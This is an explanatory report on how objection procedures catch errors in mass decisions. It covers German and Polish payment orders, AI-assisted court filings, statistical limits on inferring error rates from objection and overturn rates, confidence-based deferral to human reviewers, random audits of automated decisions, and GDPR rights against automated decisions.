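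The reply also depends on where the decisions come from. A creditor who sues normally has a record of an unpaid account and must pay a court fee, both of which discourage completely baseless claims. Michigan's system could accuse someone of fraud because of a mismatch in its data, at almost no cost to the agency. This is an inference, but an AI system that searches millions of accounts for suspicious activity would resemble Michigan's system more than a creditor with an unpaid bill. Its operator could not assume that people who stay silent have accepted the accusation.

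## Abuse by claimants and by objectors

Some claimants and defendants use the procedure even though they know they are in the wrong. A claimant may pay the small fee for a false claim, hoping that the defendant will stay silent. Defendants who know the claim is valid may still sign the objection form, hoping that the claimant will give up or at least need months to prove it. Whether either tactic is worthwhile depends on what it costs and how the other side usually behaves.

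### When a false claim pays

Suppose the garage starts billing people 600 euros for repairs it never made. Each application costs 40 euros. Half of the recipients do not object, and the garage collects from a fifth of those. If someone objects, it drops the claim. On average it collects 0.5 × 0.2 × 600 = 60 euros per application, which leaves a gain of 20 euros after the fee.

The collection rate is roughly Poland's, and the other numbers are assumptions. According to Szczekocki and Kowalski, Polish bailiffs received 2.2 million applications to enforce electronic payment orders in 2022 and successfully completed 439,000 cases, or 20 per cent. A fraudster could collect more often than an ordinary creditor by choosing victims who have money.

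| Assumptions | Average recovered | Fee | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half stay silent, a fifth of those pay | €60 | €40 | €20 |
| Only 30% stay silent | €36 | €40 | −€4 |
| Victims have money, so 80% of the silent ones pay | €240 | €40 | €200 |
| The fee is four times as high | €60 | €160 | −€100 |

The less likely the garage is to be caught, the larger a penalty must be to deter it. A false claim gains the garage 20 euros on average, so the fine must exceed 2,000 euros if one false claim in 100 leads to a fine, and 20,000 euros if only one in 1,000 does.

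A fixed penalty also favours those who cheat on a large scale. A claimant who sends 100 such claims at once gains 2,000 euros on average before any penalty. If each claim carries a 1 per cent risk of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is about 63 per cent. A single fine of 2,000 euros would then cost the claimant about 1,270 euros on average, so cheating would still be profitable. A penalty that deters bulk claimants has to grow with the number of false claims or end their access to the procedure.

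Padding a genuine claim is even cheaper, because it normally adds no court fee. If the garage adds an unjustified 30 euros to a real bill, even a small chance of success makes this worthwhile. At the rates in the first row of the table, the addition brings in 3 euros per claim on average. That is trivial for a garage, but a company that padded 100,000 claims a year would gain 300,000 euros.

### Padded, expired and invented claims

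This may be why the inflated extra charges that German courts noticed after the 1977 reform came mainly from regular users. According to the German government, these claimants usually lowered their lump sums when a court asked them to itemize. Claimants lose little by submitting an inflated bill if they only have to correct it.

The lawyer Przybecki (2013) wrote in *EPU* that professional debt collectors in Poland sent all their claims to the electronic court without checking whether the debts had expired, and that pointing out the expiry was often enough to defeat a claim. Przybecki's firm represents people who object, so it sees more bad claims than a typical lawyer would. But filing without checking makes commercial sense, because the fee is low and claimants can upload lawsuits in packages.

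Przybecki published this note on 2 July 2013, five days before the rule against older debts took effect. New cases fell from 2.73 million in 2013 to 1.92 million in 2014, then rose to 2.45 million in 2015. *Funkcjonowanie w praktyce przepisów o elektronicznym postępowaniu upominawczym* (Rylski, 2015) links the fall to the new rules. Claimants may have rushed to file old debts before the deadline, which would have raised the 2013 figure and exaggerated the fall. The reform also required claimants to supply the defendant's national identification or tax number, which kept out some claims for a reason unrelated to the age of the debt.

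An invented claim can succeed even against a company that would certainly have objected. The German Federal Court of Justice's ruling *4 StR 292/13* (2013) concerned a woman who applied for an automated payment order for 180,960 euros against a company, citing a service contract that did not exist. For service, she gave the address of her mother, who was a partner in the company. As the two had agreed, the mother neither objected nor told the other partner. The daughter obtained an enforcement order, had the company's bank account seized and received 184,324.60 euros.

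Fraud in German law requires the deception of a person, and the woman had dealt with a program. A separate offence of computer fraud covers the use of incorrect data, but some legal scholars doubted that it applied, since the court does not examine whether the claim exists. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed. It reasoned that a court officer who knew a claim was invented would have to refuse the order, and issues it only on the assumption that the claimant has met the legal duty to tell the truth. Entering a lie into the program was therefore equivalent to telling it to the officer. The woman received a one-year suspended sentence, which also covered four counts of helping someone else misuse entrusted money.

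A false claim can also reach the court through a claimant who believes it. Poland's human rights commissioner, the Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2025), asked a court to reopen an electronic payment order against a woman whose identity had been stolen. The thief had collected personal data from people applying for remote work as junior accountants and used hers to take out a loan in August 2023. Another company bought the debt that December and sued her 16 days later for 2,474.09 zlotys. Punishing dishonest claimants would not have deterred the thief, who never had to deal with the court.

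### Orders that only stop the clock

Some claimants apply for a payment order even though they expect an objection. In Germany, serving the order stops the limitation period, so a claimant who has left a lawsuit until the last days of December can fill in the form quickly and work out the reasons for the claim later.

The Bundesgerichtshof's *XI ZR 536/14* (2015) concerned a man who had bought a flat in 1992 with loans from a bank and accused the bank of not informing him properly. On 30 December 2008, when his time to sue was about to run out, his lawyer applied for a payment order for 134,198.62 euros. The application stated that the man owed nothing in return, although he would have had to give the bank the flat in return for the money. The amount claimed also included 59,198.62 euros that he still owed the bank on the loans. The bank objected, and the man did not set out his reasons until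 May 2010.

The Federal Court of Justice held that he had knowingly made a false declaration and could not benefit from the order, so his claim was too late. He also lost the smaller claim he might have made honestly, for his loss minus the value of the flat, because otherwise he would have risked nothing by lying. This deters lying more strongly than letting claimants withdraw unjustified extras. But it requires proof that the claimant knew the declaration was false, and the court distinguished him from a claimant without legal training who does not understand the rule.

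### Objecting to gain time

A defendant who owes the money can also abuse the procedure. The garage's customer can delay an enforcement order for months just by signing a form.

Objecting just to delay payment is risky for the debtor. Ekert and colleagues estimate that when a dispute over 500 euros ends in a judgment, the loser's costs are about 450 euros. The debtor therefore saves 500 euros if the creditor gives up, but pays an extra 450 if the creditor goes on and wins. On average, the debtor gains only if creditors give up in more than 47 per cent of such cases. Debtors with no seizable income or property have less to fear from the costs, so the threat of a lawsuit is least effective against the people least able to pay.

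Nobody counts objections made in bad faith, so the closest figures are for what defendants do later. In up to 23 per cent of the civil cases in Bavaria's local courts in 2025, the defendant lost by default, accepted the claim or withdrew an objection. Most of these cases did not begin as payment orders, so the share among defendants who had objected to a payment order could be higher or lower.

Even a default after an objection is poor evidence of delaying tactics. The defendant may have thought the objection was all she had to write, or she may have moved. A defendant who loses after a full hearing may have sincerely believed that, for example, a garage had overcharged her. A withdrawn objection is the clearest sign of delaying tactics, but withdrawals are rare in Bavaria, and some probably followed a settlement.

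Objections made only to delay payment probably place a modest burden on the trial courts. If a quarter of the German payment-order cases that went to trial courts in 2019 had involved such objections, that would have been about 80,000 cases, or less than 2 per cent of the year's payment orders. But this estimate leaves out the most successful delays, because if a creditor gives up straight away, the case never appears in the trial courts' figures.

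### Fees, costs and penalties

Raising the fee for claims deters people who invent small debts, but it doesn't stop claimants from padding real ones, and it makes honest claims more expensive. A fee for objecting would discourage defendants from objecting just to delay payment, but it would also deter poor defendants with good defences, one of the problems the European Court of Justice identified in *Profi Credit Polska*.

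Making the loser pay the winner's costs is more precise, since the burden falls on whoever turns out to be wrong. It deters solvent defendants from objecting without a reason and claimants from taking weak cases to trial. It has little effect on the garage that invents repairs, because the garage drops every claim a defendant objects to and wins the rest by default.

Provisional enforcement is meant to deter delay by letting the creditor collect while the case is pending. In Germany it applies to a defendant who waits for the enforcement order before objecting, so she gains nothing by waiting. But an honest defendant who missed the first letter may also have to pay and then try to recover the money, which a fraudulent claimant could have spent by then.

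Signing a declaration takes an honest claimant almost no effort. On its own it probably deters few determined fraudsters, but it gives a court something definite to punish, as in the case of the flat buyer. It can also help identify the culprit. When Germany prepared to accept claims on data carriers such as magnetic tapes, it required a handwritten signature on the covering letter so that investigators could find whoever was responsible.

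One argument against the new criminal offence that Germany considered in 1980 was that intent is difficult to prove. One state justice ministry also objected that the offence would move responsibility from civil to criminal law. Poland's 2013 reform partly avoids the problem of proving intent. According to Rylski, the court can fine a claimant who gives the wrong identifying details for a defendant, either in bad faith or through lack of proper care. This rule should deter careless bulk claimants more than a law that punishes only deliberate lies.

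Excluding repeat abusers would take away all their future gains, so it suits the large-scale cheating in the calculation above. To do it fairly, a court would have to link each claimant's cases and investigate the suspicious ones. A central court such as the one in Lublin already has the records in one place. A high objection rate could prompt an investigation but would not prove abuse, since a company may simply deal in claims that people often dispute.

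### AI and the cost of going to court

AI tools are making speculative claims and objections easier to file, but more so in some procedures than in others. In the German procedure, the claimant enters a catalogue number and the defendant needs only to sign the objection, so a chatbot saves either of them little writing. It saves much more where people have to set out facts and legal grounds.

American federal courts are a good place to look for this effect, because suing there without a lawyer is difficult and costs $405. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.3 per cent of them before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16.9 per cent afterwards. Their filings rose from an average of 4,152 cases a quarter to 6,423, while cases with a lawyer fell by 3 per cent. Their share rose by less than 0.1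 percentage points a year before the release and by about 3 points a year after it.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found almost the same increase in similar court data. They also ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1 per cent of the complaints from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026, and wrongly flagged only one of about 800 from before the spread of AI.

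Self-representation rose in consumer credit and foreclosure disputes, where a plaintiff mainly needs a well-organised account of what happened, but not in patent cases, which require sustained expertise. This pattern makes it more plausible that AI caused the increase. The timing does not prove it, because everyone gained access to the tools at once, which left no control group.

Other courts and agencies report similar pressure:

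- Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles employment disputes, used to receive slightly more than 30,000 cases a year. It received about 44,000 in 2024–25 and expected 50,000 to 55,000 in 2025–26. Its president, Adam Hatcher, considers AI the only reasonable explanation, but Tomlinson and Meers (2026), in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, caution that it is still unclear how much of the growth AI has caused.
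- In San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits from 2026, leaving aside debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.
- Britain's public bodies are struggling with complaints that people write with AI, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*.
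- Bavaria's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, face delays from unsound AI-assisted claims, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Legal Advice Overwhelms Bavarian Social Courts* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents.

More claims do not necessarily mean more abuse. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of complaints whose style suggested AI and 53.6 per cent of others from the same period. The AI-style complaints did not win more often. They are somewhat weaker on average, but the gap is too small for a court to treat AI writing as a sign that a case is baseless. Many of these plaintiffs may have a real grievance and no money for a lawyer. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* reads Shah and Levy's findings as a hint that AI might be helping such people reach a court. Levy is more doubtful about the benefit,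 saying in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that such plaintiffs still very rarely win.

Weak cases still take up time. Shah and Levy counted the court-record entries made in the first 180 days of cases in which someone had no lawyer. By mid-2025 the number per court was 158 per cent above its average before the spread of AI, partly because there were more cases. Lee (2026) reports in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* that mortgage companies face a wave of lawsuits with fabricated citations and long-discredited arguments. A borrower can now produce pages of such arguments at almost no cost, while the company has to pay a lawyer to answer.

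Most of this evidence concerns people who bring claims, and it may not apply to people who defend themselves. In England, the share of claims that defendants contest barely rose in the year to mid-2026, even though a defence there needs reasons, which AI can help write. The mix of claims may hide some of the change, but AI has clearly not yet led most defendants to respond.

Even if an organisation requires written reasons from people who object to its AI system's decisions, the effort of writing them will probably deter fewer people than it used to. This is an inference from the court figures. The change could be welcome if it helps people with good objections to raise them.

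### How courts have responded to AI filings

Courts have so far relied mainly on penalties and limits for individual filers. In Minnesota, a federal court dismissed a man's handwritten claim for $275,000. Three months later he returned with a typed complaint and 50 further filings, all prepared with ChatGPT and Claude. According to TechSpot, court staff had to read and register every one before the court dismissed the case again. Judge Patrick Schiltz then ordered that anything else he sent be shredded. In British Columbia, the appeal judge Susan Griffin warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*).

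Such limits protect a court from one persistent person but probably do little about the overall increase. Cohen-Sasson found that AI-style complaints came disproportionately from people filing for the first time, who have no record of abuse.

A growing number of American courts warn people without lawyers that using AI could get them fined or their case dismissed, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*. Such a warning can reach first-time filers, but if it discourages all use of AI, it also deters people who would have used a chatbot to explain a sound claim more clearly. A penalty for invented citations would be more precise. Futurism reports that courts also often order self-represented filers to pay for the work their AI-written motions cause. Lawyers described bills that rose from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands, which many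 people without a lawyer probably could not repay.

The Fair Work Commission is taking a milder approach by adding a question about AI use to its forms. Applicants can lie, but the answers could help the Commission estimate how much of its extra work comes from AI. According to Gowling WLG, the senior British judge Lord Briggs wants courts to write rules for AI before it becomes embedded in their work, because the rules for the earlier move to digital procedures came late and piecemeal.

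## What an objection rate says about errors

Courts and agencies often publish how many people objected to their decisions and how many of them won. Neither figure counts uncaught errors. Simple algebra shows how much these figures narrow the possible number of uncaught errors, and what else an organisation would need to find out.

Let *e* be the share of all decisions that are wrong, *a* the chance that someone contests a wrong decision, and *b* the chance that someone contests a right one. Assume for now that a reviewer examines every objection and always reaches the correct result. A share *ea* of all decisions is then both wrong and contested, and a share (1 − *e*)*b* is right but contested anyway. This gives three formulas:

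- Objection rate: *o* = *ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*
- Overturn rate: *v* = *ea* / *o*
- Share of errors among uncontested decisions: *u* = *e*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *o*)

An organisation can count *o* and *v* from its own files. To work out *u* it also needs *a*, which it cannot find there.

### The same published rates with different errors

The same published objection and overturn rates can occur with very different error rates, depending on what share of wrong decisions people contest. Suppose an organisation makes a million decisions, people contest 5 per cent of them (50,000), and reviewers overturn half of those (25,000). If people contest half of all wrong decisions, there were 50,000 errors in total, and the 25,000 uncontested errors are about 2.6 per cent of the 950,000 uncontested decisions. If people contest only one wrong decision in ten, there were 250,000 errors, and about 23.7 per cent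 of the uncontested decisions are wrong.

| Chance that a wrong decision is contested (*a*) | Chance that a right one is contested (*b*) | Wrong decisions in total | Uncaught errors | Share of uncontested decisions that are wrong (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% | 27,800 | 2,800 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 50,000 | 25,000 | 2.6% |
| 25% | 2.8% | 100,000 | 75,000 | 7.9% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 250,000 | 225,000 | 23.7% |
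| 5% | 5.0% | 500,000 | 475,000 | 50.0% |

In the last row, people are as likely to contest a right decision as a wrong one. The contested decisions are then in effect a random sample of all decisions, so the overturn rate equals the overall error rate. Michigan's fraud findings came close to this pattern, since the appeals and the agency's first review reversed almost the same share.

People with a wrong decision should usually be more likely to object than people with a right one. If so, the share of errors among uncontested decisions is at most the overturn rate, which is 50 per cent in this example. The published rates also set a lower limit on the overall error rate, since reviewers found 25,000 errors, or 2.5 per cent of all decisions. The range between these limits is too wide to be very useful in practice.

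A change in the objection rate is just as ambiguous. A better notice might double both *a* and *b* in the fourth row of the table, much as the Boston mailings doubled the response rate. The objection rate would then rise from 5 to 10 per cent with no additional errors, and the overturn rate would stay at 50 per cent. A manager who used the objection rate to measure quality would conclude that the decisions had become worse, although 25,000 more people had had a wrong decision corrected.

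### When reviewers make mistakes

Real reviewers miss some errors and overturn some correct decisions. If they overturn a share *s* of the wrong decisions that reach them and a share *f* of the correct ones, the published overturn rate is *vs* + (1 − *v*)*f*, where *v* is now the true share of errors among contested decisions.

Suppose reviewers overturn 80 per cent of the wrong decisions they review and 5 per cent of the right ones. For the published rate to still be 50 per cent, 30,000 of the 50,000 contested decisions must have been wrong. Reviewers overturned 24,000 of these and 1,000 right decisions, while 6,000 people with a justified objection lost. If people contest half of all wrong decisions, 3.2 per cent of the uncontested decisions are wrong, compared with 2.6 per cent if reviewers made no errors. If people contest only a tenth, the figure is 28.4 per cent instead of 23.7.

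These assumptions are not especially pessimistic, since the law students in the Los Angeles experiment made mistakes at broadly similar rates even with software help. Reviewers who rarely admit a mistake probably also lower *a* over time, because people have less reason to object if they expect to lose.

### Checking a random sample

The direct way to estimate *u* is to draw uncontested decisions at random and examine them properly. In the example above, 100 files would be enough to tell the two main cases apart. A reviewer should find about three errors if 2.6 per cent of the decisions are wrong, and about 24 if 23.7 per cent are. If the organisation uses ten errors as the cutoff, the chance of confusing the two cases is less than one in a thousand.

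A sample with no errors does not prove that all the decisions are correct. If a share *p* of the decisions is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples of more than 30 patients to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. With 300 error-free files, up to 1 per cent of the decisions could still be wrong, which would be 9,500 of the 950,000 uncontested ones. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, the organisation would need 3,000 error-free files.

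American unemployment insurance has a permanent check of this kind. The US Department of Labor requires states to draw weekly random samples of paid and denied claims, which independent state investigators audit whether or not anyone appeals. The samples probably would not have caught Michigan's false fraud findings, because those concerned benefits the agency had already paid. An organisation therefore has to sample from every kind of decision it makes.

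Small samples give only rough estimates. In a specimen report from the US Department of Labor for a fictitious state, auditors examine 128 of 24,304 denials and estimate that 11.55 per cent were improper, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points. For another type of denial, the estimate is 0.76 per cent plus or minus 1.48, which extends below zero. The usual formula for such intervals works badly when there are hardly any errors. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback note that it breaks down completely when there are none. They call the 3/*n* rule very accurate for large samples.

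In American health insurance, the share of refusals overturned on appeal has been far higher than the share found wrong in a random sample. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) drew a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts and, where necessary, doctors reviewed the files, and HHS OIG found that 13 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. According to JD Supra's summary of HHS OIG's earlier work from 2018, insurers had reversed about 75 per cent of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed. Treating that overturn rate as the error rate for all refusals would overstate errors almost sixfold.

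With KFF's appeal rate of 7.5 per cent for 2019, these figures allow a rough estimate of *a*. Successful appeals made up 0.75 × 7.5 = 5.6 per cent of all refusals. If 13 per cent of refusals were wrong, patients and doctors contested about 43 per cent of the wrong ones and about 2 per cent of the right ones, and about 8 per cent of the uncontested refusals were wrong. The sample was small, however, and *a* would be about 63 per cent if the error rate were 9 per cent, or about 33 per cent if it were 17 per cent. The figures also come from different years, and some appeals succeeded only because of new documents. If those refusals were not errors in the inspector general's sense, people contested a smaller share of the real errors than estimated here.

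A sample of German payment orders would be harder to check, because the files contain no evidence. An auditor would have to ask the garage for its invoice and ask the customer who did not object whether the garage had repaired her car. This would take longer than reading a file, but a court would need to do it for only a few hundred of the millions of orders.

### Making objections informative

In Shavell's theory of appeals, an objection is good evidence of an error because the losing party often knows whether the court made a mistake (Shavell 1995, *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*). If mainly people with a wrong judgment appeal, a higher court can correct errors cheaply because it examines only a small share of all cases. This may cost less than making every trial more accurate. It also explains why the losing party, rather than the higher court, starts an appeal.

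The argument depends on the cost of appealing. In *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, Shavell (1996) states in a footnote that only people with a wrong judgment appeal if *R*c > *c* > *R*n, where *R*c is the average return from an appeal if the court made an error, *R*n is the return if it did not, and *c* is the private cost of appealing. The state can add a fee if this cost is too low or a subsidy if it is too high.

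Suppose the garage's customer saves 600 euros if her bill is cancelled, and a reviewer cancels 90 per cent of wrong bills and 10 per cent of right ones. An objection is worth 540 euros to her on average if the bill is wrong and 60 if it is right. If objecting costs her 30 euros in time and trouble, she objects either way. A fee of 100 euros raises the cost to 130, so she objects only if the bill is wrong. If she needs a lawyer who charges 700 euros, she never objects, but a subsidy of 300 would make objecting worthwhile when the bill is wrong.

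With such a price, *a* is 100 per cent and *b* is zero. The objection rate then equals the error rate, and every error is caught. This is the only situation in which a low objection rate proves that few decisions are wrong.

This works only if people learn of the decision and can recognise an error, unlike the German borrowers who did not know that their loan contracts were void. The reviewer must also be better than chance at telling right decisions from wrong ones, because otherwise *R*c and *R*n are the same and no price can lie between them.

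The fee for objecting would also have to rise with the amount of the bill. With the same reviewer, an objection to a wrong bill for 50 euros is worth 45 euros, and an objection to a correct bill for 5,000 euros is worth 500. A flat fee of 100 euros would therefore deter the customer whose bill is wrong but not the one whose bill is correct.

Schwartz, in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, questioned the assumption that judges draw no conclusions from the appeal itself. If only people who had been wrongly judged appealed, a judge could reverse every case. But then everyone who lost would have a reason to appeal, and an appeal would no longer be evidence of an error. Shavell replied that judges are expected to decide on what happened at the trial, and that citing the mere fact of an appeal as a reason would be considered unseemly. An organisation that automatically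 granted every complaint to save review time would have the same problem once people noticed.

Actual appeals are far from this ideal. About three quarters of American appeals fail, according to Shavell's *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010). One reason is that appellants do not pay the other side's costs or the court's. In Shavell's example, an appeal costs $100,000, of which the appellant pays $40,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The appellant will appeal if the chance of success is above 16 per cent, but the appeal is worth its full cost only above 40 per cent. A fee could bring the two thresholds together, though Shavell acknowledges that high fees conflict with the view that everyone should have access to an appeal.

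Shavell therefore suggests letting appellants choose a cheaper preliminary review, after which the court decides whether to hear the full appeal. If this review costs $20,000 and reliably separates strong cases from weak ones, it is the best choice when the initial chance of success is between 23 and 69 per cent. The case should end if the chance is lower and go straight to a full appeal if it is higher. A cheap preliminary review would also suit an organisation that wants more people to object without giving each one a full review, although this is an inference from a model of courts.

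### Contested cases are not typical

After someone objects, the parties also decide whether the dispute reaches a judge. In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that cases that go to trial are not a representative sample of all disputes. If both sides can see who will win, they settle to save the cost of a trial. Trials therefore tend to involve close cases, in which each side can believe it will win. Under certain conditions, claimants would win about half of these trials regardless of the legal standard.

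Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the mechanism with an example of two parties who read the same facts slightly differently. In a case near the legal borderline, one might put the claimant's chance of winning at 50 per cent and the other at 16 per cent, a large enough gap to make a trial likely. In a case far from the borderline, an equally large difference in how they read the facts leads to estimates of 2.2 and 0.1 per cent, which leaves them almost nothing to dispute.

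The evidence supports the general point better than it supports the prediction of 50 per cent. In Studdert and Mello's study of medical malpractice claims, experts read the files of both settled and tried cases. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10 per cent went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of those that did not, so the trials alone would have made doctors look more careful than they were.

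Selection can also work the other way. Klerman studied private criminal prosecutions from the thirteenth century, when judges for a time asked juries for a verdict even if the parties had already settled. Juries convicted 82 per cent of defendants in cases that had not settled and 37 per cent in cases that had. Without information about the settled cases, a researcher could not have known the direction of the bias in either study.

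Payment orders go through this selection twice, since the defendant decides whether to object and the claimant then decides whether to pursue the claim. If the garage drops every claim it cannot prove, judges will see mostly valid bills and rule for the garage. We could infer little from its high success rate about the customers who objected, and even less about those who did not. Similarly, an organisation that corrects its obvious mistakes as soon as someone complains will have a lower overturn rate in formal reviews than one that defends them.

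The figures still provide some information despite these biases. Klerman and Lee reject Priest and Klein's further claim that nothing can be inferred from the share of trials that claimants win. If an organisation's overturn rate jumps after a software update while its notices and rules for objecting stay the same, worse decisions are a plausible explanation, which the organisation can test by reviewing a random sample of decisions.

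### Escalation by the system's own confidence

An AI system can also help choose the cases for human review. In selective prediction, the system decides only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. Learning to defer goes further by training a rule for when to hand a case to a human expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces this approach to papers from 2018 and 2020. A good rule also considers whether the human is likely to do better. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes training examples that include the experts' decisions, and warns against relying too heavily on experts who make mistakes.

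Under the simplest rule, the system should act alone when its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold is 90 per cent. A small change in a system's scores can greatly change how many decisions need review, as *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) found with answers to mathematics problems. A slight adjustment moved one model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers it could give without review fell from 73 per cent to zero.

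The formulas for objections apply here too, with *a* as the share of wrong decisions that the system marks as doubtful and *b* as the share of right decisions that it marks as doubtful. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a program that rules on appeals and rates its own confidence. On 139 test cases, it reported high confidence in 72 of its 103 correct decisions and 23 of its 36 wrong ones. If a human had reviewed every decision without a high confidence rating, *a* would have been 36 per cent and *b* 30 per cent. The reviewer would have found 13 errors in 44 cases, compared with about 11 in 44 cases picked at random. The error rate among the unreviewed cases would have been 24 per cent, only slightly lower than the 26 per cent for all 139.

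### Overconfident but useful for ranking

A system's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. In recent tests, AI models have mostly been overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98 per cent confidence in its answers and was right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on computer tasks before starting, and all overestimated them, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

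The gap was even wider on unsolved problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, let ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. On the 87 valid problems, its average estimated chance of success was 61.7 per cent, but it solved nine, or 10.3 per cent.

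Its estimates were still useful for ranking. A randomly chosen problem that it solved had a higher score than a randomly chosen one that it did not solve about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. It solved four of the 17 problems that it had scored at 75 per cent or more, and five of the other 70. An organisation with a fixed review capacity needs only such a ranking, since it can send the lowest-scoring cases to its reviewers until their time runs out. But it cannot work out from the ranking how many errors remain in the cases they never see.

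Training can improve the ranking. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to estimate at each step whether it would complete a task. In three test environments, its scores were close to chance at separating successful from failed attempts before training. Afterwards they ranked a successful step above a failed one 68 to 85 per cent of the time. But in two of the three environments, the number of steps taken and the length of the model's output predicted success about as well or better, so part of the improvement may reflect how long the attempt had lasted.

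Confidence scores and customer objections tend to miss different errors. The customer knows that the garage never repaired her car, while a system that reads a flawless invoice has good reason to be confident. The system may recognise an unlawful interest rate that the customer overlooks, and it can flag a decision even if the notice went to the wrong address. This comparison is an inference, but it suggests using both. A second AI system adds less if it resembles the first. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that sending an automated judge's unsure verdicts to a second judge worked better than sending random verdicts for the same money, but errors that both judges made stayed uncorrected.

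### Adding random checks to confidence scores

A confident system can still be wrong, so Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) combine confidence with random sampling in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*. A human reviews every decision below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. If that share is 2 per cent, each error found above the threshold represents about 50 errors. Such an error raises the threshold sharply, so humans review more cases, while each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly.

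Over time, this keeps the share of all errors that escape review (1 − *a*) close to a target chosen in advance. The mathematical guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are worthless, although bad scores lead to more reviews. In tests on screening harmful AI responses, annotating interviews and labelling data, the share of escaped errors was generally close to the target. The guarantee is weaker when errors are rare, and it assumes that the human is always right.

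A bank may learn only months later whether a payment was fraudulent. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that past data alone cannot guarantee the current error rate of automated decisions. The bank's records so far could be exactly the same whether today's automated decisions are all right or all wrong. The bank therefore has to assume some limit on how quickly the error rate can change, and the older its audits are, the more change it must allow for.

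The analysts who review doubtful cases also have to do the audits. In Deng's simulations on three sets of financial data, too few audits delayed automation because evidence built up slowly, while too many eventually created more work than they saved. On one set, the system could decide 67 per cent of cases automatically, but analysts still had to examine 46 per cent of all cases once the random audits were included.

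## Objections to automated decisions and the humans who review them

An organisation that uses random audits or confidence scores chooses which automated decisions a human checks. In Europe, the affected person can often demand a check as well. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has included this right since it took effect in May 2018.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

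Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a machine takes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the regulation is the refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or she has explicitly agreed. When the organisation relies on the contract or on her agreement, it must let her give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human look at it.

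Suppose the garage lets customers pay in instalments, and a program at its finance company turns down the owner of the repaired car. She can ask the company for a free human review. It normally has one month to tell her what it has done about her request, or up to three if the case is complex. The refusal stands in the meantime, and remains in place if the reviewer agrees with the program. If she had been objecting to a German payment order instead, a letter to the court would have stopped it without anyone having to agree with her.

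Article 18 comes a little closer to a suspension. If the customer says the company's data about her are wrong, she can demand that it stop using them while it checks them. This keeps the disputed data out of new decisions but doesn't lift the refusal she has already received.

Failing to object also has a different effect than in the payment-order procedure. Article 22 sets no deadline for contesting a decision, and an automated decision outside the three permitted situations is unlawful even if nobody complains.

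### Credit scores and explanations

The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this last point in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

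In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if clients such as banks give it a determining role in granting credit. Otherwise there could have been a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the scoring agency would say that it had decided nothing. The law firm Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which individuals do not have to invoke.

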